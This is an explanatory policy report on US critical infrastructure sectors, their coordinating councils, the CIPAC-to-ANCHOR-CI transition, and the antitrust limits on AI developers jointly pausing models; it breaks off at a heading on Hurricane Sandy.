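# Critical infrastructure sector coordinating councils and proposals to make frontier AI a sector

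## What is a critical infrastructure sector, and who coordinates it?

A critical infrastructure sector is a group of companies, public bodies and facilities that provide an essential service, such as electricity, banking or drinking water, and that the United States government deals with collectively. There are 16 sectors, each with a lead federal agency, a council of companies, a council of officials and, usually, a centre where members exchange warnings about threats. Private companies own much of the infrastructure, so the system depends largely on their cooperation. It has developed since 1998 in response to terrorism, natural disasters and cyberattacks. Some advocacy groups now want a separate AI sector that would include frontier AI developers, the companies that train and deploy the most capable general-purpose models.

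### The definition in law

Congress defined critical infrastructure in the USA PATRIOT Act in October 2001. The definition is now in *Critical infrastructures protection* (42 U.S.C. § 5195c). It covers physical and virtual systems and assets that matter so much to the country that their "incapacity or destruction" would have a "debilitating impact". The harm can be to the nation's security, to its economy, to the health or safety of the public, or to several of these at once.

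The test is how much harm would follow if something stopped working. Ownership makes no difference, and a software service can qualify as readily as a dam. Congress set no numerical threshold for "debilitating", and section 5195c neither lists what qualifies nor gives a procedure for deciding. The words "incapacity or destruction" also fit a power station that shuts down better than a system that keeps running and does harm, which is one way an AI model could cause an emergency.

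The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) that coordinates this work nationally, has used broader language for its own analysis. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) reports that soon after its founding in 2018, CISA listed 55 "national critical functions", including functions whose "disruption, corruption, or dysfunction" would be debilitating. CISA uses the list to study risk, and the list does not change the statute.

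Under section 5195c, the government should also work in partnership with companies and other non-governmental organisations to keep disruptions "rare, brief, geographically limited in effect" and "manageable". The section gives no agency the power to order a company to do anything.

### Four presidential directives

Congress wrote the definition, but presidents built most of the sector system by directive. Bill Clinton began it in 1998 with Presidential Decision Directive 63 (PDD-63). He told federal agencies to work with private companies and to eliminate significant vulnerabilities within five years. The Congressional Research Service observes that the scale of the systems made this impossible, and officials settled for managing the risk. The voluntary partnership model lasted, as did the information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), through which companies in an industry pool what they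 know about threats. In December 2000, however, a congressionally chartered commission still found the ISACs "embryonic".

George W. Bush issued Homeland Security Presidential Directive 7 (HSPD-7) in December 2003, after Congress had created DHS and terrorism had become the main concern of infrastructure protection. The directive told agencies to identify, rank and protect critical assets against deliberate attack. The national database of these assets was poorly compiled. DHS's inspector general reported in 2006 that it had grown from 160 assets in 2003 to 77,069, including petting zoos and water parks. Cities also counted assets differently, with San Francisco entering its whole light rail system as one asset and New York entering subway stations one by one.

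Hurricane Katrina had shown in 2005 that a levee system could fail catastrophically without a terrorist attack. In February 2013, Barack Obama replaced HSPD-7 with *Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience*, usually known as PPD-21. He dropped the requirement for asset lists and called for resilience against "all hazards", meaning the ability to withstand disruption from any cause and recover quickly. The current list of 16 sectors dates from PPD-21.

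*National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* (Biden, 2024), known as NSM-22, rescinded PPD-21 but kept the 16 sectors. It confirmed CISA's director as national coordinator, but its larger change was a move towards mandatory requirements. Voluntary approaches had "meaningfully mitigated risk", Biden wrote, "but more must be done". He told lead agencies to develop minimum security requirements for their sectors and to propose new powers to Congress where existing ones fell short. He also ordered CISA to keep a confidential list of "systemically important entities", organisations whose disruption could cause cascading damage across the country.

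It is hard to establish whether NSM-22 still governs. In *Executive Order 14239*, Trump (2025) gave his national security adviser 180 days to review it and the government's other infrastructure policies, and to recommend what to revise, rescind or replace. The order itself rescinded nothing, but it called for more responsibility for state and local governments, a "risk-informed" approach in place of an all-hazards one, and a move "beyond information sharing to action". The 180 days ran out in September 2025. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service reported that the policy documents to implement the order were still not available.

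DHS had by then told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that implementation of NSM-22 was on hold. GAO recorded in a February 2026 status note on its *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that DHS did not expect final guidance before June 2026, and that agencies would need more time to act on it. By that account, NSM-22 was still formally in force but suspended in practice while under review, with no replacement yet.

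The pause has already delayed work on AI. GAO had examined 17 AI risk assessments that lead agencies wrote for their sectors, and found that none measured both how much harm a failure could do and how likely it was. GAO asked DHS for better guidance, which DHS now estimates it will complete in March 2027.

### The lead agency

Each sector has a sector risk management agency, the federal department or agency that leads the government's work with that sector. DHS leads or co-leads ten of the 16 sectors, largely through CISA.

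| Lead agency | Sectors |
|---|---|
| Homeland Security | Chemical; commercial facilities; communications; critical manufacturing; dams; emergency services; information technology; nuclear reactors, materials and waste |
| Homeland Security with the General Services Administration | Government services and facilities |
| Homeland Security with Transportation | Transportation systems |
| Defense | Defense industrial base |
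| Energy | Energy |
| Treasury | Financial services |
| Agriculture with Health and Human Services | Food and agriculture |
| Health and Human Services | Healthcare and public health |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Water and wastewater systems |

The sector list depends on presidential directives, but the lead agencies' duties do not. Congress put those into law in January 2021, in section 9002 of the defence authorisation act for that fiscal year, so they continue whatever becomes of NSM-22. They now form section 665d of title 6 of the U.S. Code. A lead agency must:

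- help companies to identify and reduce risks to their systems;
- assess and rank the risks to the sector as a whole;
- act as the sector's day-to-day contact in the federal government, and chair its government council;
- ease the exchange of threat information and intelligence;
- support the response to incidents and the restoration of services;
- take part in emergency planning and exercises.

These are duties to help. An agency may recommend security measures under section 665d, but the power to require them must come from another law and may belong to a different body. For example, DHS is the lead agency for the nuclear sector, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission oversees how its licensees protect their reactors.

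In the U.S. Code's *Sector Risk Management Agencies*, Congress also required DHS to re-examine the list of sectors at least every five years and GAO to report periodically on how well the lead agencies perform. In 2023, GAO criticized CISA for having no milestones or timelines for completing its part of the work.

### The councils and the ISAC

Companies form the sector coordinating council themselves. In NSM-22, Biden described these councils as "self-organized and self-governed". Their members are owners and operators, trade associations and other industry representatives, none of them appointed by the government. Companies send their own staff at their own expense. A council gives the industry a single channel to the federal government. NSM-22 requires the lead agency to consult the council every two years, both when the agency assesses the sector's risks and when it writes a plan to reduce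 them. Competitors who meet officials in private need legal protection. A framework called CIPAC provided it until March 2025, and DHS proposed a successor, ANCHOR-CI, in July 2026 (Geller, 2026, *DHS proposes new critical infrastructure security framework*).

The company council has a government counterpart, the government coordinating council, which exists mainly to keep officials from contradicting one another. According to CISA's *Government Coordinating Councils*, a representative of the lead agency chairs it, with a DHS official as co-chair, and makes sure that the right federal, state, local and tribal bodies have seats. Taxpayers fund it through agency budgets. When federal departments disagree about their shared responsibilities, they take the matter to a Federal Senior Leadership Council, then to the National Security Council if they still cannot settle it.

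The councils discuss plans and policy, while analysts at the ISAC do the operational work of collecting reports of attacks and faults, looking for patterns and sending out warnings. Members' fees fund most ISACs, and the federal government has supported a few. That support has become less certain. The Congressional Research Service cites state cybersecurity officials who reported in September 2025 that help from CISA's regional offices, and from some federally assisted ISACs, had diminished.

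Joining any of these bodies is voluntary. Companies remain responsible for securing their own equipment and pay for improvements themselves, although CISA has offered free services such as vulnerability scanning. Regulators set binding rules alongside the partnership. In 2026, GAO counted 117 federal cybersecurity regulations for private entities, issued by 37 agencies across nine sectors. A 2022 law will also require many infrastructure companies to report serious cyber incidents to CISA. CISA proposed the detailed rule in April 2024, and in February 2026 DHS was still arranging meetings to hear objections to it.

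### How a warning travels

Suppose a hospital chain finds an intruder in the software that controls its drug pumps. If everybody cooperates, the news travels roughly as follows.

1. The chain's security staff call the health sector's ISAC. They may also call the FBI, which pursues the attacker, and CISA, which helps victims to secure their systems. Under the voluntary partnership all of these calls are the chain's choice.

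2. Analysts at the ISAC compare the report with others they have received. They remove the chain's name and keep the technical traces, such as the internet address the intruder used and the files left behind. They send these to the membership, and rival hospital chains can search their own networks for the same traces. A warning has now reached the victim's competitors without passing through the government.

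3. If the chain or the ISAC shares the report with officials, the Department of Health and Human Services, as lead agency, passes the information to CISA. Section 665d requires it to keep CISA's director aware of threats in the sector, in real time where possible.

4. CISA looks for the same activity in other sectors, since a flaw in a drug pump's software may also exist in a factory or a water plant. Intelligence agencies add what they know about the attacker. Under NSM-22 they should issue such reports at the lowest possible level of classification, for example by separating the part that companies may see from the part that would reveal a source.

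5. CISA sends an alert across sectors, and the health department sends one to hospitals, directly or through the ISAC. Material meant for the company council goes through the lead agency or in coordination with it. If officials learn of a specific and credible threat to a particular company, they should warn that company promptly.

This system is weakest at the first step, when a company decides whether to report an intrusion. The Congressional Research Service notes that a company that reports one risks its reputation and may invite lawsuits or a regulator's attention. Without the report, the ISAC and CISA may have nothing to pass on. A competitor that receives the alert decides for itself whether to act on it.

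### Where AI companies sit now

AI has no sector of its own. The closest existing sector for an AI developer is information technology, which includes hardware manufacturers, software developers and service providers, along with the internet as a key resource. A company that sells access to an AI model over the internet easily fits that description. DHS is the sector's lead agency.

However, few of the leading developers are on the sector's company council. CISA's *Information Technology Sector* lists about 140 members, including chipmakers, cloud providers, small security consultancies, several trade associations and the industry's own ISAC. Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Apple are members, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are not. Whether the council includes any frontier AI developer therefore depends on whether Microsoft and Amazon count as such, since they train their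 own models but have much older businesses in software and cloud computing. Google has an indirect link through Mandiant, a security company it bought in 2022, which is listed separately.

The list is weak evidence of who attends today. It is undated, and it shows Cylance and BlackBerry as separate members although BlackBerry bought Cylance in 2019. A second version of CISA's *Information Technology Sector*, also undated, differs by fewer than a dozen names and omits the same five developers. A developer could also be represented by a trade association without being listed itself.

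*The Invisible Backbone*, published in August 2026 by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the lack of formal recognition leaves AI without mechanisms for public-private coordination and information sharing. This slightly overstates the limits in the rules, since nothing in the IT sector's published scope excludes AI developers, but it fits the membership lists fairly well. The IT council's 140 members also have interests ranging from routers to payroll software, so the council has no particular reason to prepare for the failure or misuse of a frontier model. A separate AI-ISAC, which the White House proposed in July 2025, would provide a way to exchange warnings but would not by itself create a council.

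CISA's leadership has been moving away from broad sectors. In 2026 its acting director, Nick Andersen, told an airport security conference that the agency was concentrating on "crown jewels", the systems whose disruption would do the most damage, such as power grid connections or health care databases. He was unenthusiastic about treating AI as critical infrastructure. GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure* quotes him as saying that "the things that go into AI and make it work are probably critical", by which he meant data centres and communications. He regarded AI itself as something that infrastructure produces. On that view, a data centre could be a crown jewel even if the company whose model runs there was not.

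The approach makes some sense because an agency with limited staff can protect a short list of systems more easily than a whole industry. But DHS has tried lists before, and the results after HSPD-7 were not encouraging. CISA and others complained that even a much stricter successor, which held 1,404 assets in May 2021, was of little use. CISA also has fewer people to do the work after staffing cuts, and is rebuilding with a year-long schedule for reviewing its capabilities (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*). Its October 2026 strategic plan gives special attention to supply chain security. *CISA promises proactive critical infrastructure defense in new strategic plan* (Geller, 2026) notes that the plan mentions AI only briefly.

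## How can competing companies and officials meet in private?

Two laws complicate private meetings between competing companies and officials. The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) of 1972 requires openness when a federal agency takes advice from a group of outsiders. Antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to limit competition, even if an official is present. The sector councils have been exempt from FACA for most of the past twenty years, but they have never had a general exemption from antitrust law. The lack of one would matter a good deal if AI companies ever had to agree to switch off a system.

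### What FACA requires

An agency that sets up an advisory committee must give it a written charter and a balanced membership. It must hold the committee's meetings in public, make the papers available and announce each meeting in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal of official notices. Officials may close a meeting for specific reasons, such as to protect trade secrets, but they normally still have to give 15 days' notice, which may be too long to wait during an attack on the power grid.

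The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) applies to committees that an agency has "established" or "utilized", according to federal guidance reproduced by FindLaw. The Supreme Court read "utilized" narrowly in *Public Citizen v. Department of Justice* (1989), holding that FACA did not cover a lawyers' committee that the Justice Department consulted about judicial nominees. In practice, officials look at a group's purpose. CISA (2024), answering common questions about the councils, warned that FACA may apply when officials meet regularly with the same organisations to obtain consensus advice.

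Officials may brief twenty power companies on a new threat without triggering FACA, and they may ask each company separately what it thinks. If they ask the twenty to agree on a recommendation and return with it next month, they have something close to an advisory committee. A sector coordinating council that meets its government counterpart to give joint advice fits this description almost exactly. The companies can still meet on their own, since FACA regulates only how the government takes advice.

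### Section 871 and the creation of CIPAC

Section 871 of the Homeland Security Act of 2002, now codified in *Title 6* of the U.S. Code, allows the secretary of homeland security to establish advisory committees and exempt them from FACA. The secretary must publish a notice identifying each exempt committee's purpose and membership. Every committee ends after two years unless the secretary extends it in writing. Each extension can last up to two years, and there is no limit on the number of extensions.

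DHS left this power unused for more than three years, partly out of respect for open government. It first used it in March 2006 and explained why in the founding notice, *Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council* (2006). Private companies owned about 85% of critical infrastructure, by the estimate DHS cited, and were reluctant to tell the government where that infrastructure was vulnerable. FACA had exceptions for sensitive material, but DHS and the Justice Department thought relying on them carried a serious risk of lawsuits. It might also be impossible to hold a closed meeting at short notice. If the papers became public, an attacker could learn which facility to hit to cause failures elsewhere.

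Much of this case came from DHS's advisory committees. The one that called the exemption "essential" included infrastructure executives, so it was hardly neutral. But GAO had separately recorded the same reluctance among companies in the chemical industry and elsewhere.

The result was the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), which was more a legal framework than a council. FACA did not apply when a sector's company council and government council met under CIPAC to form joint advice.

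### How a CIPAC meeting ran

The organisers first sent an agenda to a designated CISA official, who checked that the meeting was meant to produce consensus advice on infrastructure security. If so, the official signed a notice of compliance, and CISA normally posted an outline of the agenda online. A trained CISA employee attended, confirmed that both councils were represented and kept out anyone not on the list. Under DHS's *Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council Charter* (2022), CISA staff could also end a meeting that strayed from its purpose.

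Outside experts could explain technical points but could not help form the advice. Participants could not use what they heard to win government contracts, and could not pass it to the press or public without written permission. CISA kept a record of who attended, what they discussed and what they concluded. The advice then went to the responsible federal official, who did not have to follow it.

CIPAC was also a poor place to negotiate regulation, because the law on rulemaking requires transparency. CISA allowed officials to seek feedback on a rule before publishing it, but warned that a closed meeting was not necessarily the right forum. CIPAC's budget was small by federal standards, with at least five full-time staff and $1.1 million a year under the 2022 charter.

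### The gap from March 2025 to July 2026

On 19 February 2025 Trump ordered his advisers to identify unnecessary advisory committees for termination. Kristi Noem, then secretary of homeland security, ended eight DHS bodies effective 7 March, including CIPAC and an AI safety board that DHS (2024) had also exempted from FACA under section 871. DHS's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025), published six days after the terminations took effect, gave only one reason for ending CIPAC, that it was in the department's "best interest". According to Smart Cities Dive, officials added little beyond vague remarks that CIPAC was not flexible enough for modern threats.

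The company councils could legally continue after Noem removed the exemption, because they were self-organised and their own meetings had never counted as CIPAC meetings. Companies could still talk to one another, listen to government briefings, share warnings through their ISACs and individually report incidents to an agency. But they had lost the protected setting for working out joint advice with officials.

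The oil and gas sector pulled back further and stopped giving the government its cyber working group's findings, according to FDD's *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute. Industry representatives told reporters that their sectors had stopped raising some sensitive subjects with officials. CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity* describes operators who felt "blindsided", many of whom lost access to threat intelligence they relied on.

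This testimony comes from the affected industries, and nobody has published a count of the meetings that were prevented. The claim is plausible given how FACA works, because a company's lawyer who is unsure whether a conversation is exempt will usually advise against having it, even if most such conversations would have been lawful.

Industry groups complained to Congress in 2025. Andrew Garbarino, a Republican who now chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, promised to look into it and speak to the administration, CyberScoop reported. DHS confirmed in January 2026 that it was working on a replacement. Turmoil in the department's leadership delayed the replacement until the summer, by which time Markwayne Mullin had succeeded Noem.

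### What ANCHOR-CI changes

DHS published its notice of the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI) on 1 July 2026. Section 871 requires only a published notice to create a committee exempt from FACA, and the Rural Health Information Hub's *Establishment of the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience* (2026) summarises the document as announcing the new body's establishment, though some news reports called it a proposal. The councils under ANCHOR-CI give "group advice" to the secretary through CISA's director, which would trigger FACA without an exemption.

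There are four types of council:

- sector councils, which continue the existing pairs of company and government councils;
- cross-sector councils, for threats and dependencies that affect several sectors;
- industry councils, for industries that serve many sectors without belonging neatly to any;
- regional councils, for companies and governments in one part of the country.

CIPAC already had sector and cross-sector councils. The new regional councils reflect the administration's wish to move responsibility towards states and localities, but the new industry councils may prove more useful. In HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI*, Kelly Rae Murray, a former CISA official, lists cloud providers, data centre operators and "advanced technology firms" among the businesses that have not fitted neatly into a sector. An AI developer would fit in an industry council even if AI were not made a sector.

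CISA now has much more say over who takes part than it did under CIPAC, when the companies chose their own members. Under ANCHOR-CI, a sector's lead agency can recommend members, but CISA's director makes the final decision. CISA also approves the councils, their leaders and their outside experts, and can appoint additional members. DHS requires each council to include organisations of different sizes and from different places.

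FDD sees advantages in this because CISA might assemble the right people quickly when a threat emerges, without waiting for an industry to reach consensus. It could also correct unevenness between sectors. In 2022, CISA's own industry advisers found "variation in the collective capability of each sector" to help with national risks. When DHS launched the framework, Mullin similarly promised "the right people in the room", according to HSToday's *CISA Announces New Advisory Council to Strengthen Partnerships and Secure Critical Infrastructure*.

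The government could already form groups quickly under the 2022 CIPAC charter, which weakens the argument about speed. The charter let a lead agency set up an ad hoc group for an urgent threat, chair it alone and decide who belonged. CISA could do much the same across sectors. The new power therefore mainly affects the permanent councils.

Murray warns that federal approval may bring bureaucracy and political considerations, and may weaken the independence that made the councils useful for candid discussion. She has a stake in the outcome, because she runs an organisation that brings sectors together and hopes to play a part in the new system. Still, her concern is reasonable. A company that has just criticised CISA may worry about losing its seat, and officials gain little from a council that tells them what they want to hear. FDD favours the change but also wants CISA to publish its criteria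 for membership and explain its decisions.

Much of this depends on bylaws that were not included with the notice. According to HSToday, DHS left out many of the provisions in the CIPAC charter, including ethics requirements, meeting procedures, record-keeping and membership lists. Section 871, however, requires the notice to identify an exempt committee's membership. In 2006 DHS named the councils' existing leaders in an appendix and promised the full list within about a month.

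ANCHOR-CI runs for two years, after which the secretary can renew it. Section 871 sets the same limit for every committee created under it, and CIPAC lasted 19 years on two-year terms. Jennifer Lyn Walker, who directs infrastructure cyber defence at the water sector's ISAC, found the limited term concerning. CIPAC's abrupt end shows that the larger danger is a secretary terminating the framework partway through a term, and nothing in section 871 prevents that.

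### Did ANCHOR-CI drop a liability protection?

Liability protection stops others from suing or penalising a company over what it has shared or done. Smart Cities Dive reported that CIPAC had this protection and ANCHOR-CI does not. WaterISAC's *CISA Announces New ANCHOR-CI System for Public-Private Infrastructure Security Collaboration* (2026) repeated this, and Errol Weiss, chief security officer of the health sector's ISAC, spoke of the "legal protections built into the old CIPAC framework". But FDD wrote that ANCHOR-CI preserves CIPAC's legal protections.

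The founding documents support FDD, though there was less to preserve than either side implies. Section 871 lets the secretary exempt a committee from FACA, but neither it nor the 2006 notice mentions any other immunity. The 2022 charter contains no clause on liability or antitrust, and it makes CIPAC's activities "subject to all applicable laws". It directs participants who want confidentiality to mark their information under another federal law that protects it. DHS replaced that charter in September 2024, but CISA described the changes as "administrative updates and clarifying information". In any case, a secretary cannot create immunity from lawsuits by rewriting a charter.

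DHS used the same power to exempt ANCHOR-CI from FACA, in almost the same words. Both exemptions open with "In recognition of the sensitive nature of the subject matter involved". CIPAC had been exempt from FACA since 2006, so CyberScoop was also mistaken in presenting ANCHOR-CI's exemption as a key difference between the two.

Experienced people thought otherwise because CIPAC did reduce legal risk indirectly. A competitor, regulator or plaintiff's lawyer could not sit in on a closed meeting, and participants had annual training on how to mark sensitive papers and signed an acknowledgement of the rules. Until ANCHOR-CI has its own bylaws, companies have good reason to miss those rules. Their complaint about legal exposure is also fair, but they were exposed under CIPAC too.

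### Which law protects what

The argument over ANCHOR-CI shows how easily people confuse different protections. The FACA exemption lets the meeting be held in private, but it does not determine what happens to the documents, whether anyone can use them in court, or whether the companies may act together afterwards.

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request records that a federal agency holds, and CIPAC's records were always subject to it. An agency can withhold some material under the act's nine exemptions, which cover classified information, trade secrets and confidential commercial information, among other things. The agency's FOIA office decides document by document, so a company cannot be sure that what it shares will stay private. States have their own public records laws, and CISA warned that some of these do not explicitly protect infrastructure information. A document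 that a federal agency can withhold might therefore become public through a state agency that attended the same meeting.

**Protected critical infrastructure information.** The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 gives more certainty. If a company voluntarily submits information about the security of critical infrastructure to DHS and requests protection in the required form, DHS must withhold it from FOIA requests. State public records laws cannot compel its disclosure either. If the company acted in good faith, government bodies and private litigants may not use the submission directly in a civil lawsuit without the company's consent, but they can use the same facts if they obtain them independently. The act does not give immunity for conduct that the submission describes.

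The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that follow its rules from lawsuits over sharing "cyber threat indicators", such as the technical traces of an attack, and defensive measures against them. It also gives competitors an antitrust exemption for exchanging this material or helping one another prevent, investigate or mitigate a cyber threat. The act does not permit competitors to fix prices, divide markets or exchange information about "future competitive planning".

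The act has become unreliable because companies can depend on it for new exchanges only while an extension is in force. It lapsed on 1 October 2025, and Congress revived it that November for only a few months. A further extension ran to 30 September 2026.

**Antitrust defences.** Outside that act, competitors may still share technical safety information in many circumstances. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said in 2014 that properly designed exchanges of cyber threat information were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. But that guidance covered information sharing, and a joint decision to withdraw a product is harder to defend.

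Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on mobilising industry, gives companies a defence against antitrust claims over joint action. The president, or an official with delegated power, can invite companies to make a voluntary agreement if conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence, which the act defines to include protecting critical infrastructure. The sponsoring official must give at least seven days' notice of any meeting to draw up the agreement. Justice Department and FTC officials take part in these meetings, and a full transcript must be kept. Before the agreement takes effect, the attorney general must find that a less anticompetitive agreement could not reasonably achieve the same purpose.

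A company that acts within an approved agreement has a defence against antitrust claims and, in an emergency, may also have one against breach of contract claims. Section 708 has its own FACA exemption for activities that comply with it, so the companies would not also need ANCHOR-CI.

### Three AI developers and a shared pause

Suppose three AI developers learn that the same trick makes all their models help intruders take over power station controls. Each needs about three days to fix the problem and would rather suspend its service in the meantime, but fears losing customers to the other two, whose models have the same flaw. They ask to meet CISA and the Department of Energy to discuss a joint suspension.

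| Protection | What it would do for the three developers |
|---|---|
| FACA exemption | Let them give officials joint advice in a closed meeting, if they meet within an approved ANCHOR-CI council |
| FOIA exemptions | Allow officials to withhold some of the papers, such as trade secrets |
| Protected critical infrastructure information | Keep a properly submitted report on the flaw confidential, and prevent its direct use in civil lawsuits |
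| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act | If in force, let them exchange details of the trick and ways to block it; its cover for a joint suspension is doubtful |
| Section 708 agreement | Give them a defence for the suspension itself, if officials approved a suitable agreement beforehand |

Without a section 708 agreement, the developers can probably discuss the flaw, but agreeing on the pause would be legally risky. A plaintiff would call the pause an agreement to restrict output, because for three days customers could buy less than competition would have provided. The developers would answer that the pause was brief, responded to a documented danger and ended when the flaw was repaired. Courts often weigh a restriction's benefits to competition against its harms, and the developers would have a respectable case for such a narrow pause.

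A safety argument alone would not win the case, though. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices led to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was dangerous. The developers would have to show that their pause served customers and the market, for example by keeping a product trustworthy enough to sell.

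Having officials in the room would not protect the companies from antitrust liability either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies pointed out that federal officials had known of their scheme to support prices. The Court held that informal approval gave no immunity, because Congress had set a specific procedure for obtaining it. Informal encouragement from CISA's director would not give immunity either. A closed council could even increase the companies' legal risk, since its minutes would show who attended and what they concluded, and a court could order the minutes disclosed despite the FACA exemption.

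On 18 September 2026, four AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, in federal court in northern California, alleging that the companies illegally agreed to slow the development of AI. They hope to represent subscribers nationwide. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the complaint centres on 12 September, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together. Leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed. The plaintiffs say a slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable.

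The complaint draws on the companies' public statements. Amodei had acknowledged the antitrust problem and asked the government to mediate the talks "or at least enable" them. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) notes that the complaint also uses OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's remark that his company would not wait for a waiver. The plaintiffs still have to prove an agreement. Companies may lawfully reach the same decision separately, even after reading about one another's intentions, and four executives who publicly endorse an idea have not necessarily committed to anything.

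The pause by the three developers in the example would be much easier to justify than an open-ended slowdown, because it would last only days and address a known flaw. But the agreement would be easier to prove, and so would the harm, since subscribers would lose a service they had already paid for.

The plaintiffs do not object if a company slows down on its own. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) adds that they also do not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. The Supreme Court has long protected joint requests for government action from antitrust liability, so the three developers could urge officials to order a suspension, if any official has the power to do so. Or each could suspend service alone and accept the loss of customers.

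States may offer another route. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* that a state can authorise companies to cooperate on AI safety without breaching federal antitrust law. Under the Supreme Court's rules, the state would have to adopt a clear policy and actively supervise what the companies did, which would take time to set up.

AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for something simpler, a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow development together. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports an attempt to pass one through Congress. The Trump administration has been hostile to the request and believes the leading companies want protection from rivals, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's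 Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson has questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and an exemption.

Some commentators outside the government also doubt that a new exemption is needed. Hanley and Rao call the request a "ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) and propose another structure for safety talks. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) discusses whether safety cooperation among competitors fits within existing antitrust law or requires clearer guidance from agencies. Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

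The suspicion that leading companies want a pause to keep out competitors is somewhat plausible for a long slowdown, which could protect their position, but much less so for a three-day suspension, when customers can switch to a smaller rival. Section 708 looks like the best existing tool for a short suspension, but its notice period alone is longer than the emergency in the example. Officials and developers would therefore have to negotiate the agreement in advance, including what kind of danger justifies a pause, who declares it and when service resumes.

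## What has the electricity industry's council delivered in a crisis?

Electric utilities agreed decades ago how they would help one another after a storm, including who would pay for borrowed repair crews. Since 2013 they have also had a council of chief executives, the Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council. The council is the usual model for other industries because its members can commit their companies' staff and equipment immediately. The older agreements explain more of the industry's success in storms than the council does. Much less public evidence exists about how well either works in a cyberattack.

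### A council of chief executives

The idea for the council predates Hurricane Sandy, which struck in October 2012 and which the industry now associates with the council. In 2010 the National Infrastructure Advisory Council (NIAC), whose members advise the president, recommended talks between the White House and the chief executives of electricity and nuclear companies. A group of chief executives met the secretaries of energy and homeland security in July 2012, and officials gave the industry a classified briefing that September. According to a history by the Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council (2016), its forerunner first convened in January 2013. So when Sandy struck, some of the executives already knew the officials, but the council did not yet exist in its present form.

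The *Electricity Sub-Sector Coordinating Council Charter* (2023) sets the council's membership at 27. The three co-chairs come from investor-owned utilities, publicly owned utilities and customer-owned cooperatives. They sit on an executive committee with the heads of the matching trade associations: the Edison Electric Institute, the American Public Power Association and the National Rural Electric Cooperative Association. The other 21 members are executives, including 12 who represent investor-owned companies and two who represent Canadian companies. The United States has more than 3,200 electricity providers, so most are represented only through an association.

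The three associations also staff the secretariat. The charter describes the council as "non-advocacy", but the associations lobby for their members, and the council's work is not always clearly separate from that lobbying. The American Public Power Association lists "energy dominance", a slogan of the Trump administration, among the council's main priorities.

On the government side, the Department of Energy leads the Energy Government Coordinating Council (2019), which also deals with the oil and gas industry. The chief executives often talk to more senior officials, including cabinet secretaries and White House staff. The charter requires only one meeting a year, but E&E News described three, at which the chief executives and senior security officials shared classified information about threats.

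Members normally get ten business days' notice of a meeting, but the co-chairs can call one at short notice "to prepare for or respond to an event of national significance". The charter has no other rule for activating the council in an emergency, and it does not list the events that qualify. It also does not let the council bind its members, so a chief executive who promises 200 line workers during a call is acting for the company. The federal government can issue emergency orders to the grid, but the council cannot.

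### Who does what

A chart by the Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council (2019) shows that other bodies repair power lines and analyse malicious software, and that they keep the council's executives informed.

| Body | Who takes part | Work in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council | Chief executives and heads of trade associations | Agree priorities with senior officials, ask for government help, coordinate public messages |
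| Electricity ISAC (E-ISAC) | Analysts, with utilities as members | Collect reports of attacks and send out warnings |
| Energy Threat Analysis Center | Government and industry analysts, under the Department of Energy | Study threats together, combining intelligence with what companies see on their networks |
| Mutual-aid groups | Utilities' operations staff | Match available crews with the companies that need them |

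The E-ISAC belongs to the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which also writes and enforces the grid's reliability standards. Utilities might hesitate to report a weakness to their regulator, so NERC keeps the E-ISAC's analysts separate from its enforcement staff. The Department of Energy started the newer Energy Threat Analysis Center as a pilot in the early 2020s, partly because a company may see an intrusion without knowing who is behind it, while an intelligence agency may know the attacker but not what is happening on the company's network.

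NERC also runs GridEx, a regular exercise that tests these arrangements. The 2013 exercise involved about 2,000 people at more than 200 sites, and included a tabletop session where 31 senior executives and officials worked through the hardest decisions. The National Infrastructure Advisory Council's *Executive Collaboration for the Nation's Strategic Critical Infrastructure* (2015) reports that these leaders learned how long an outage would last if attackers destroyed large transformers, since the industry has no large stock of spares. Government and industry then strengthened an existing programme for replacing transformers and began writing a playbook that sets out who talks to whom in a crisis and how leaders allocate scarce equipment.

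### Hurricane Sandy in numbers

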